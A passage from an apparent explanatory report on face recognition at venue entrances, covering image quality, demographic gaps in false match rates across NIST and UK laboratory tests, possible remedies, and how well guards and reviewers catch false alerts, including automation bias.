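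Critics say NIST tests on unrealistically good images. NIST accepts that its images don't cover every kind of defect, but answers that false matches are common for some groups even in good portraits, so bad photography can't be the main cause. It agrees that poor images cause more missed matches. Their effect on false matches varies between algorithms and isn't fully understood.

Angle is one such defect. Grother writes that face recognition should work when the head is turned or nodded by no more than 5 degrees and tilted by no more than 8. In his charts, misses and false matches both increase as the head turns away from the camera. The best software now works at much larger angles. Ten algorithms found his 2004 portrait when he searched with a full profile, and again with a picture of his head pitched by 55 degrees. Searches with other pictures of him failed, and in one case his portrait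 wasn't among the first 50 results.

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, measured how low resolution affects searches that use a fixed threshold. Using police-style photographs of Black men, they enrolled some of the men, then searched with later pictures of both those men and men who weren't enrolled. With a threshold chosen on good pictures, they found 99.8 percent of the enrolled men. When they shrank the search pictures to 18 by 18 pixels, which leaves the eyes about six pixels apart, they found 33 percent with the same threshold. At 14 by 14 pixels they found about 1 percent.

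Unenrolled men were rarely matched falsely in those searches of blurry pictures, because all scores had fallen, including those for correct matches. An operator who noticed the misses would naturally lower the threshold. For a list of 2,500 men and the smallest pictures, the researchers calculated the threshold at which the two error rates are equal. At that threshold, the search found 72 percent of the enrolled men and wrongly matched 28 percent of the others. If an arena had such poor pictures of all its visitors, the same threshold would wrongly flag about 5,000 people a night.

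Low resolution can also cause false matches even if no one changes the threshold, as in Grother's example of the tiny face. The safest course is probably to wait until the visitor is close enough for the face to reach a minimum size before searching it.

A bad photograph on the watchlist does more harm than a bad frame from the camera, because the software compares it with everyone who comes in. Suppose that one of the 1,200 entries is a grainy crop from a group picture, and that it matches one stranger in 1,000 instead of one in a million. That entry adds 18 false alerts a night, nearly doubling the arena's total. Such an entry is easy to find because the log records which entry triggered each alert, so an operator that reviewed the log every week could replace or delete the photograph.

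### Teenagers, twins and siblings

A photograph of an adult stays useful for many years, but teenagers' faces change quickly. Grother reports a test, on 1.6 million border photographs, of a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to the police. When the enrolled picture showed a young teenager and the search picture was ten years newer, the algorithm missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men. It worked best for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60, and some other companies' algorithms did much better with teenagers. An arena that lists a 24-year-old using an old school photograph found online may therefore fail to recognize him.

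According to Grother, 0.7 percent of Americans are identical twins and 2.4 percent are fraternal twins. A list of 1,200 people would therefore include about eight with an identical twin and 29 with a fraternal twin. Their twins add few false alerts to the arena's total, since most will never visit. But an identical twin who does come will probably set off an alert on every visit, however much the arena spends on software.

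Fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than other brothers and sisters. In Grother's comparison, their scores mostly fall between those of strangers and those of identical twins, and a strict threshold can tell many of them apart. Ordinary siblings are far more common than twins, and they are more likely than strangers to visit the same supermarket or support the same team. The formula treats every visitor as a random stranger to everyone on the list, so it doesn't account for this.

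### Testing whether a visitor is on the list at all

Every search has a closest match, even when the person isn't on the list. A threshold accepts or rejects that match based only on its score. Two recent papers use the order of the search results instead, on the theory that a real match should be more stable than a chance resemblance.

*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether the closest match is the right person, using the ranks of that person's other photographs. If Joanne Pike's picture is the closest match and the visitor really is Pike, her other enrolled pictures should also be near the top. They should be scattered further down if the visitor is a stranger who matched because of the same expression or lighting. The researchers trained a small neural network to make this judgement from the ranks of three further photographs,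 so the method needs four pictures of each listed person, while a list built from law firms' websites usually has only one.

A preliminary test on good photographs of white women ran each search twice, once with the woman enrolled and once without her. When the top two results were photographs of the same person, there was an 85 percent chance that the woman was enrolled. That figure starts from a 50 percent chance, because she was enrolled in half of the searches. At the arena, only five of the roughly 18,000 visitors are on the list, so the same evidence about a random visitor would raise the chance that she is listed from 0.03 percent to 0.16 percent.

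The evidence is more useful after an alert, when it could raise the 17 percent to about 54 percent for a visitor who has already passed the strict threshold. This assumes that the ranks add information that the score doesn't, which is only partly true, because a close lookalike will tend to do well on both. The pattern also did not hold for poor pictures with FaceNet, an older algorithm, so a venue with old software would gain little.

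Pangelinan and colleagues need only one photograph per person, but they search with ten versions of an algorithm, each trained from a different random starting point. They treat the visitor as enrolled only if all ten return the same person first. They expect a real match to come first every time, whereas for a stranger the versions will usually return different lookalikes.

On good pictures, this rule recognised nearly all of the enrolled men and correctly rejected between 92 and 94 percent of the others. With two versions instead of ten, it rejected 60 to 65 percent. On the 14-by-14-pixel pictures, it recognised between 28 and 46 percent of the enrolled men and rejected 97 or 98 percent of the others. A single threshold would have to be reset for each level of picture quality to be right equally often, and nobody can predict how blurred the next face at a door camera will be.

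The paper also reports that when all ten versions agreed, they had the right man 97 to 100 percent of the time. This figure evidently covers only searches for men who were enrolled. If it covered everyone, it couldn't reach 100 percent on good pictures, where the ten versions also agreed on a wrong man for 6 to 8 percent of those who weren't enrolled. Those cases matter most for an arena, because 8 percent of 18,000 visitors is more than 1,400 people, compared with 22 with the strict threshold.

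The method therefore suits a detective who has one blurred picture and wants to know whether to trust the result, but it would be useless on its own at a door. It might do better as a second check on alerts that have already passed the threshold. If it rejected 92 percent of the arena's 22 false alerts, two would be left, and precision would rise to about 70 percent. The actual gain would almost certainly be smaller, because a stranger who looks enough like Joanne Pike to pass a strict threshold will probably match her in the other nine versions too. Pangelinan and colleagues didn't test this use. They also blurred their pictures artificially, studied only Black men, and used ten versions of one design trained on the same data, which may share more mistakes than ten unrelated products would.

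## How error rates differ by race, sex and age

A visitor's chance of resembling someone on the list varies with sex, age and ancestry, and with some software it varies enormously. The estimate of 22 false alerts a night at the invented arena does not include this variation. Engineers call such a gap between groups a demographic differential. Guards stop more innocent members of a group that has a higher false match rate (FMR). A higher miss rate lets more of a group's listed members walk in unnoticed, which is mainly a problem for the arena.

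### From guessing sex to matching faces

*Gender Shades* (2018), the study that made the subject famous, tested how well software could tell whether a face was a man's or a woman's, not whether it could recognize individuals. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, graded their skin tones, and ran the photographs through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

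Software that guesses sex labels one photograph as male or female, while face recognition compares two photographs and doesn't need to know the sex of anyone in them. A program that mistakes Clare Denham for a man in every picture could still match those pictures with one another perfectly. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that people had widely cited errors in guessing sex as evidence against face recognition, and set out to measure whether matching had a similar problem.

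*Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photographs, the study used country of birth in place of race and limited the comparison to 24 countries that have had little long-distance immigration.

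The groups differed mainly in their rates of false matches. One group's rate was often 10 times another's, and sometimes more than 100 times, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the immigration photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although a number of Chinese algorithms had low rates for East Asian faces. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. Women had higher rates than men, and children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

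The groups with the most misses varied with the type of photograph. In mugshots, which police take with a standard set-up meant to suit all races, Black and white Americans had the fewest misses. In lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more. Grother and colleagues found some highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable gap in false matches between groups, which suggests large gaps are avoidable.

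### NIST's current figures

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a set of tables last updated in March 2025, lists each algorithm's false match rate (FMR) for 50 groups, defined by two sexes, five age bands and five regions of birth. Every comparison uses good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age band and region. For each algorithm, NIST uses the same threshold for everybody, set so that the overall FMR is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000.

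The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises the results for the top-performing algorithm, which falsely matched pairs of West African women over 65 in about one in 50 comparisons and pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 in about one in 15,000. Before rounding, the rate for the women was 358 times the rate for the men.

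Even the men's rate is higher than the overall 1 in 33,000. The overall figure must therefore come from a wider mix of pairs, presumably including many pairs of people who differ in age, sex or origin. A supplier could truthfully quote an FMR of 0.00003 for software that has a higher rate for both groups.

The ratio of 358 compares the highest and lowest rates among 50 groups, some of them small, so chance probably inflates it. Averages over the ten best algorithms are a better guide. On average, West Africans had about 23 times the false match rate of Eastern Europeans, women had 4.6 times the rate of men, and people over 65 had 2.9 times the rate of people aged 20 to 35.

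Some of the regional gap may come from errors in the records. If an official files one of a woman's visa photographs under another name, the software will correctly match it to her other photograph, but NIST will count a false match. Such mistakes may be more common in some countries than others. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that the gap between racial groups is about 1.5-fold in practice. He has seen more real deployments than most researchers, but his company sells the software, and the estimate comes from a private conversation. Misfiled photographs would have to be very common to explain the difference between his estimate and a 23-fold gap.

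### Who else is on the list

NIST compares people only with others of their own group, but an arena compares each visitor with everyone on its list. Suppose each visitor belongs to either group A or group B. At the arena's threshold, two strangers from group A match once in a million comparisons, and two from group B match ten times in a million. For simplicity, assume that nobody matches a person from the other group.

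If all 1,200 people on the list belong to the visitor's own group, the FPIR, the share of unlisted visitors who set off an alert, is 0.12 percent for group A and 1.19 percent for group B. The ratio is 9.9. It falls just short of ten because a visitor who resembles two people on the list still sets off only one alert. With a mixed list, the ratio can be almost anything:

| People on the list | Group A visitors flagged | Group B visitors flagged | Ratio |
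|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 from A, 120 from B | 11 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 600 from A, 600 from B | 6 in 10,000 | 60 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 120 from A, 1,080 from B | 1 in 10,000 | 107 in 10,000 | 90 |

If a tenth of the arena's 18,000 visitors belong to group B, the last list produces about 21 false alerts a night, 19 of them for people in group B. A list built from group memberships can easily produce this pattern, since a protest movement or a religious association often draws its members from one community. The software then wrongly flags other people from that community who have no connection to the movement or association.

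The mix of people on a list also distorts published comparisons of error rates. In one example from NIST, searches for unlisted East Asian women returned a false match about 200 times as often as searches for unlisted Eastern European women. In another, searches for unlisted West African women did so about 19 times as often. But the collection held photographs of 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If people match mostly within their own group, dividing each rate by the number of women from that group in the collection gives a fairer comparison, with gaps of about 60-fold and 50-fold. With a different algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

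### British tests on the same 401 people

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has tested several police systems with the same 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. It searched for their faces among about 180,000 custody photographs. These included roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men, so an unbalanced list can't explain the ethnic gaps the laboratory found.

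In December 2025 the Home Office published the results for Cognitec software that British police use to search their national database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the share of searches that returned a match for someone who wasn't in the collection:

| Threshold | Enrolled people found | False matches, white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
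| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black men was only 0.4 percent, so an average for all Black people greatly understates the rate for Black women. The overall rate for Black people was roughly 140 times the rate for white people. That ratio is imprecise because the white rate of 0.04 percent probably rests on a single false match, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the groups.

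At the strictest threshold, the system made no false matches, but its miss rate still differed by race. It found 98 percent of the enrolled Asian people, 91 percent of the white people and 87 percent of the Black people.

Older people had fewer false matches here, the opposite of NIST's finding. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 0.1 percent for people aged 42 and over and 5.2 percent for people in their twenties. The ages of the people on the list probably explain part of this. Three-quarters of the custody photographs showed people aged 40 or under, so a 60-year-old had few people of a similar age to match. NIST always compares people within one age band.

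On the same day, the Home Office published a second test, of software from the French company Idemia. The software made no mistakes on the same faces over a wide range of thresholds, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). When the testers loosened the threshold until 5 percent of all searches returned a false match, the rate was 9.1 percent for Black women, 3.8 percent for white men and 3.2 percent for white women. These ethnic differences were small enough to be due to chance.

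A perfect score on 401 people is limited evidence, because only 60 of them were Black women. If one Black woman in 20 were prone to false matches, a random sample of 60 Black women would still have about a 5 percent chance of including none who were. But the comparison with Cognitec is valid, because both programs searched for the same people, and it shows that the choice of software can matter a great deal.

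### A live system on the street

The test most similar to conditions at an arena entrance used video. In the summer of 2022, the volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each, among crowds of shoppers. The laboratory later ran the recordings through Apollo 4, a live system from Corsight, against the 180,000 custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the system found 89 percent of the enrolled volunteers at a threshold of 55.

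With the volunteers' own photographs taken off the list, the system gave false alerts for three people, seven in total. The published rates for each group imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven, on half of her ten walks. A Black man and an Asian man set off one each. An average rate for Black women is a poor guide to how often the system would misidentify this woman if she went to the arena regularly.

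The laboratory calls the system "equitable" at this threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but it also notes that seven alerts are too few to reveal a difference. At a threshold of 50, which produced 21 false alerts, the gap was significant. The false alert rate was 2.67 percent for Black women and zero for white people. A system given a small test at a strict setting is therefore likely to be called "equitable" whether or not a gap exists.

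Whether the difference matters in practice also depends on the length of the list. The laboratory expects a list of 1,800 faces to produce a hundredth of the false alerts that a list of 180,000 would, which puts the rate for Black women at about 1 in 3,700 at threshold 50. Because that is below the police guideline of 1 in 1,000, the laboratory considers the difference to be of no practical importance.

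Essex Police had by then suspended its use of Corsight's software because of a Cambridge University study, Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The Cambridge researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to correctly recognise Black participants on the watchlist than participants from other groups, according to Computer Weekly. In the laboratory's test, the system also recognised Black men most often, 94 percent of the time against 86 percent for white men, though that difference could be due to chance.

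The police want a high recognition rate, and an arena would too, but it means more confrontations for people whom an employee listed by mistake. If the software recognises Black customers at a higher rate than white customers, and staff wrongly list equal numbers of each, guards will stop the Black customers more often even if the software never mistakes one person for another.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says the force chose 55 because an adviser told it not to go below 50 without exceptional need, and not above 55 because it would miss too many offenders. The system has scanned 353,000 faces without a false match since its return in April, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the laboratory's rate, a watchlist of 1,800 would have produced about six false matches. The force's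 lists may be shorter, the software may have improved, or the laboratory's rate, which is based on three people, may have been too high.

### Worse pictures, wider gaps

Few collections of security footage have both known identities and a balanced mix of people, so Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, generated 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups. He placed them in everyday scenes and degraded the pictures to look like security stills and video. He then tested eight face recognition programs, including a commercial system that forensic laboratories use.

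On the degraded pictures, the programs confused strangers of Afro-Caribbean, South Asian or Southeast Asian ancestry two to three times as often as average, and almost never confused Europeans. The order of the groups was largely the same across programs. The program that was most accurate on the still pictures had one of the larger gaps between groups on video, so buying a newer version may not narrow the gap.

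Results from artificial faces can be misleading because the image generator has its own biases. Geradts had to discard 70 percent of the West African faces it produced because they were nearly identical, compared with 26 percent of the Northern European faces. With a second generator, the gap in the strength of the evidence was about half as large. He also found hardly any difference between groups on artificial passport photographs. That conflicts with NIST's results, which come from more than a billion pairs of real portraits and deserve more weight on this point.

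He therefore repeated the comparison on real faces. In a collection of 65,351 photographs, the commercial system's FMR was 2.5 times the middle value for Indian faces, 2.1 times for Southeast Asian faces, and 0.3 times for white faces. Black faces were in the middle. In two further collections, white faces again had by far the lowest rate, but Black faces had the highest rate in one and a below-average rate in the other. An operator can expect white visitors to get the fewest false alerts from most software, but has to test its own system to find out which group gets the most.

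In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) took 30-second clips of real video showing 5,103 Brazilian politicians and searched for them among 70,861 official portraits. The politicians had declared their own race or colour when they registered as candidates. The categories include *parda*, which covers 45 percent of Brazilians and has no exact English equivalent.

On easy and medium frames, the one program tested ranked the right politician first about 99 percent of the time or more, with little difference between groups. On hard frames, where faces were blurred, covered or sideways, it did so 19 percent of the time, and accuracy differed more between groups. It was most accurate for white politicians, less accurate for Black and *parda* politicians, and least accurate for those who declared themselves yellow (the census term for people of East Asian descent) or indigenous.

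Diano and colleagues sorted frames by how closely they resembled the politician's portrait, so the hard frames are hard partly by definition. In a separate test that included people missing from the collection, indigenous politicians had the best result instead of one of the worst. The study supports the idea that bad pictures widen gaps between groups, but it can't establish a ranking of those groups. Its main result also concerns finding the right person, not stopping the wrong one.

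### Why the rates differ

A small difference in average scores can produce a large difference in false alerts, because the system applies the same threshold to every visitor. NIST notes that a system usually cannot adjust itself to the person in the picture. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers in group A follow a bell curve, and the threshold lets through one pair in a million. The threshold is then 4.75 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) above the average. If group B's scores are half a standard deviation higher, about ten pairs in a million get through.

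That shift is too small to notice in typical scores. At a looser threshold that lets through one pair in 1,000 from group A, the same shift gives group B only about five times as many false matches. The Cognitec results follow this pattern: as the threshold fell from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio of false match rates between Black and white people dropped from about 140 to 4, although many more people in both groups were falsely matched.

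The shift appears to come largely from training. A neural network trained on few faces from a group doesn't learn what distinguishes them, so it gives different people from that group similar templates. Some Chinese algorithms have low error rates on East Asian faces, which is good evidence for this explanation, because they would have high error rates too if East Asian faces were simply more alike.

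Real likeness also contributes. According to NIST, most false matches occur because two faces have similar anatomy. But whether a program treats two strangers as alike depends on which features it has learned to use, so the effects of likeness and training are hard to separate.

Poor exposure mostly causes misses. A camera set for pale faces loses detail in dark ones, and the reverse setting washes out pale faces. A camera at a fixed height also films very tall and very short people at an angle. Fixing these problems is cheaper than retraining a network, and an arena can do it itself with better lamps and a second camera. Doing so is unlikely to even out false alerts across groups, however. When Geradts corrected for picture quality, sex, age and features such as glasses, the effect of ancestry on strangers' scores shrank by only about a sixth.

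### Whether small differences matter

Defenders of the technology reply that large ratios don't matter when the rates themselves are tiny. If one group has a false match once in a billion searches and another twice in a billion, the second group's rate is double but still negligible. The Corsight test supports this argument. With a watchlist of 1,800 and a threshold of 55, Black women would set off a false alert about once in 12,000 passes. If all 18,000 of the arena's visitors were Black women, it would get one or two false alerts a night.

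The test used street video, so the reply doesn't depend on passport-quality portraits. But the days were sunny, and the organisers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones. Using the same threshold, the Cambridge researchers found that the system recognised just over half of the people on the watchlist, while the laboratory had found 89 percent. A venue that recognises only half of the people it wants to stop will be tempted to lower the threshold. At a threshold of 40, with the list of 1,800, the rate for Black women would be about 1 in 1,000, about 12 times the rate at 55.

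According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, British forces complained that a more accurate version of their database search produced fewer potential suspects, and got permission to use the biased one. Police at least have detectives who look at the results before anyone visits a suspect. Shops have an even stronger reason to choose a setting that flags more people, because they lose money on every thief they miss.

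Small error rates also add up over many visits. If shops used the Cognitec software at 0.80 with a list of 1,800, and their pictures were as good as the test's, a Black woman who visited them three times a week could expect a false alert about once in six years. An average white customer could expect to wait more than a thousand years. The risk on any given day is small for both, but in a city with 100,000 Black women who shopped this often, guards would get more than 40 false alerts about them every day.

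The reply is about the best algorithms, and a visitor usually can't find out which one a venue uses. Developers choose whether to submit software to NIST, and the versions that Grother and colleagues tested were prototypes that may not have been for sale. Buyers also keep using old software. The British police database uses a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called an earlier laboratory test "a snapshot of a single version of a single system" in Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

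So the reply is right about good software that a careful operator runs at a strict setting, but it may not hold for a particular shop. Facewatch's figure of 99.98 percent, for instance, is not broken down by race, sex or age. In the United States, regulators found higher false positive rates in the Rite Aid pharmacies that served mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

### Separate thresholds and other remedies

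The most direct remedy is to give each group its own threshold. If group B's scores are half a standard deviation higher, the arena raises group B's threshold by the same amount, and both groups have a false match rate of one in a million. The system then misses more of group B's listed members, unless their correct matches also score higher.

To choose a threshold, the system would have to guess each visitor's race and sex from the picture, the kind of task at which the programs in *Gender Shades* often failed with darker-skinned women. Visitors of mixed ancestry might get different thresholds on different visits, depending on the light. The arena would also record the apparent race of everyone who comes in, which most people would find worse than the problem it solves. Geradts rejects the equivalent method for court evidence because someone has to establish the suspect's group first and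 because the method didn't improve overall performance in his tests.

A gentler method, which needs no labels, compares each visitor with a fixed set of strangers (600 in Geradts's tests) and measures how far the match with the listed person stands out from those scores. A face that resembles many strangers then needs a higher raw score to set off an alert. On real faces at security-camera quality, this cut the gap between the highest and lowest groups from 3.2- to 3.9-fold down to about twofold. It would presumably also help the woman who set off five alerts on ten walks, whatever her group, if her face resembles many others.

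In one set of real surveillance pictures, a side effect of the method's strongest version was that 4 to 7 percent of comparisons between different people counted as evidence that they were the same person. An arena that turns the method on would have to choose its threshold again.

Better training data should help narrow the gaps in error rates by race, sex and age, and some companies have evidently improved their data or made another change with a similar effect. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of eight companies' software in NIST's tables. The gaps had narrowed for Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing but grown for the Chinese company SenseTime. The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell what caused the changes.

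Training a face recognition network on equal numbers of faces from each racial group does not ensure equal accuracy. One research collection contained the same number of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but the Asian and Indian faces consistently took up more of the picture, so a network could learn the groups under different conditions. In some experiments, networks trained on balanced data still performed unequally across groups, and less balanced data sometimes gave fairer results. Changing the training data is also a remedy only for developers, because an arena buys a system that has already been trained.

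An arena can already set one threshold for everybody, based on the group with the most false alerts. The software may then find only slightly fewer of the people enrolled. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 in Cognitec's software cut the false alert rate for Black women from 9.9 to 1.2 percent, while the share of enrolled people it found fell from 99.0 to 97.4 percent. Raising it from 50 to 55 in Corsight's software cut the false alert rate for Black women from 2.67 to 0.83 percent and lowered the share found by 2.4 percentage points. The next increase often leads to more missed matches. Going from 0.85 to 0.90 in Cognitec's software lowered the share found by another 5.5 points. The drop was largest for Black people, whom the operator would then fail to recognise more often than others.

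To set the threshold this way, the arena must measure each group's false alert rate with its own cameras and list, which takes far more people than the British tests had. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1 in 10,000 Black women set off a false alert, it would have to check about 30,000 Black women who are not on the list against it and get no matches.

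## How well staff check an alert

A false alert does little harm if the guard checks the phone, sees that the match is wrong and lets the visitor in. Operators rely heavily on this check. Foodstuffs North Island adopted its two-person check so that people would take part in every decision, according to RNZ (2025). The Federation of American Scientists quotes a commentator who thinks a simple rule requiring extra confirmation "would probably do the trick" against biased matches.

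Edakoth, Howard and colleagues published the most direct test of this idea, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, in October 2026. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces chosen with four commercial algorithms. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, with no time limit. Nine pairs showed two different people whom the algorithm would confuse at some realistic threshold, and three showed the same person on different days.

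The lookalike pairs fell into three bands, based on the strictest threshold they passed. Pairs in the loosest band passed at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000 but failed at 1 in 10,000. Pairs in the strictest band passed at 1 in 100,000 and failed only at 1 in 1,000,000. The volunteers wrongly judged 8.5 percent of pairs in the loosest band to be the same person, and 21 percent in the strictest. They accepted only 67 percent of the pairs that did show the same person.

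### Why stricter settings leave harder cases

The threshold sets how similar two faces must be for the software to report a match. At a low threshold, many false matches probably share little beyond sex, age and general face shape, and a person sees the difference at once. Raising the threshold removes those pairs first, leaving strangers with similar features, who tend to look alike to people too. Better software has the same effect, because an operator can run it at a higher threshold without missing many listed people.

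The arena's threshold, with an FMR of one in a million, is stricter than any in the experiment, so all 22 of the arena's false alerts would score above the hardest band. Edakoth and colleagues had photographs of only 2,087 people, too few to supply such close lookalikes. They expect reviewers to do worse on these. However, they picked the highest-scoring pairs in each band, so an average false match from the same band should be easier to spot.

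Staff checks do not justify loosening the threshold. With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the arena would get 216 false alerts a night, and guards who accepted 21 percent of them would confront about 45 innocent people. With a rate of 1 in a million, guards would confront 22 even if they accepted every alert.

The choice of software also affects how often guards accept a wrong match. The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but the study's figures imply that volunteers accepted roughly 17 percent of the strictest-band lookalikes returned by two of them and 29 percent of those returned by the worst. Each of those rates rests on three pairs of faces, so one pair of near-doubles could explain much of the gap. Still, a buyer who compares only the software's error rates would not find out whether its mistakes are unusually convincing.

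People are better at correcting missed matches than false ones. Barragan and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, point out that software can miss a match because of a mask, an injury or make-up, which a person may easily notice. But a missed match at a door produces no alert, so staff don't check it.

### From 22 alerts to four confrontations

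If the arena's guards wrongly accept 20 percent of the 22 false alerts, they confront about four innocent people a night. If they also accept 67 percent of the 4.5 correct alerts, they stop three listed people and let in one or two whom the software had correctly flagged.

The arena could require two guards to agree that an alert is correct. If each guard accepts 20 percent of false alerts and their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same false alert 4 percent of the time. But some lookalikes fool almost everyone. Suppose half of the false alerts fool nobody and the other half fool each guard 40 percent of the time. Each guard still accepts 20 percent overall, but both accept the same false alert 8 percent of the time.

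| Check before a guard acts | Innocent people stopped | Listed people stopped | Stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 4.5 | 17% |
| One guard | 4.4 | 3.0 | 41% |
| Two guards, independent mistakes | 0.9 | 2.0 | 70% |
| Two guards, fooled by the same faces | 1.8 | 2.0 | 53% |

Even one untrained guard spares about 18 people a night from being wrongly stopped, so the check is well worth having. But more than half of the people that guard does stop are innocent, which would mean about 440 innocent people stopped over 100 concerts.

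### Passport officers, examiners and people with a gift for faces

People can recognise their friends even in very poor photographs, but they do much worse with strangers. The average person gets 10 to 30 percent of comparisons between unfamiliar faces wrong, depending on the test (Carragher and colleagues, 2024, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams performing one-to-one face matching tasks*).

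Experience doesn't necessarily help staff check an alert. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested 24 Australian passport officers, seven specialist examiners and 48 untrained people. Each participant saw an applicant's photograph beside eight similar faces that software had picked from more than a million passport holders. They had 18 seconds to find the applicant or answer that none of the eight matched. In half of the trials, one of the eight was a photograph of the applicant from an earlier passport.

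The officers, who used such software in their daily work, were right 48.1 percent of the time, and the untrained people 47.6 percent. Anyone who answered "none of them" every time would have scored 50 percent. Officers with long service did no better than recent recruits.

The software in that test is now old, and choosing among eight faces is harder than comparing two. But White and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the size of the database, because a search through a million strangers turns up some who look like the applicant. The arena has the same problem, since its 22 false alerts come from 21.6 million comparisons.

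The specialist examiners scored 69.1 percent. They missed the applicant about as often as everyone else but picked the wrong person much less often, which is the skill an arena needs. Only seven examiners were tested, but a later comparison also found that professionals did better. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018) reports that students made more than 30 percent errors on average and professional groups less than 10 percent. But examiners may spend weeks or months on one comparison in their normal work, so their results are weak evidence of what a trained guard can do in a queue.

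That comparison also included super-recognisers, people with a natural talent for faces. *Face masks and fake masks*, a study of such people, says that, as a group, they are consistently more accurate than ordinary observers, though individuals vary. On difficult pairs they also need a closer resemblance before they decide that two faces belong to the same person, which should mean fewer innocent people are stopped.

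Most people find faces of another race harder to tell apart, perhaps because they have had less practice. This could add to the software's own differences between groups. If the software produces ten times as many false alerts per visitor for one group, and guards accept 30 percent of those alerts but 20 percent of the others, an innocent visitor from that group is 15 times as likely to face a confrontation. (The percentages are invented.)

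White and colleagues found the reverse in a comparison they had not planned. Their participants were right about 52.3 percent of the non-white applicants and 48.1 percent of the white ones. The researchers suggest that the software found closer lookalikes for white applicants because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white. The faces in a database may therefore affect accuracy more than the reviewer's own weakness does.

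### What the word "match" does to a reviewer

Edakoth and colleagues didn't tell their volunteers the software's result, but a guard always knows that the software has found a match, because the phone shows only matched pairs.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured how labels affect people's judgment of whether two faces match. In the study, 376 volunteers judged 12 difficult pairs on paper, some with a label reading "same person" or "different people". Volunteers who saw no label wrongly accepted 19 percent of the pairs that showed two people. They accepted 25 percent with the label "same person" and 17 percent with "different people". If a "same person" label raises the arena guards' 20 percent error rate in the same proportion, they would confront nearly six innocent people a night instead of four.

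This tendency to follow a machine's answer is called automation bias. Howard and colleagues found that the volunteers could tell faces apart about as well with labels as without, but the label changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before answering "same". This suggests that the bias doesn't come from looking less carefully, so telling guards to concentrate may not correct it.

Answering before seeing the system's answer doesn't remove the bias. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. The participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw a simulated system's answer and then judged again. They were right 65.3 percent of the time alone and 78.9 percent with the system's help, while the system alone was right 92.3 percent of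 the time.

When the system was wrong, its answer made people less accurate. Participants who had been guessing switched to the system's wrong answer 33 percent of the time, while those who had felt certain did so 6.7 percent of the time. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, made the system err only on the face pairs that people find easiest, and participants still often failed to correct it.

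Human checking may be more useful at the arena than these tests suggest. People with a system's help scored below the system on its own, partly because they rejected correct matches. But the tests contain equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, while five out of six alerts at the arena are false. A guard there who rejects too many alerts will let in a few listed people but will also avoid turning away far more people who were wrongly identified.

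### Checking a phone in a queue

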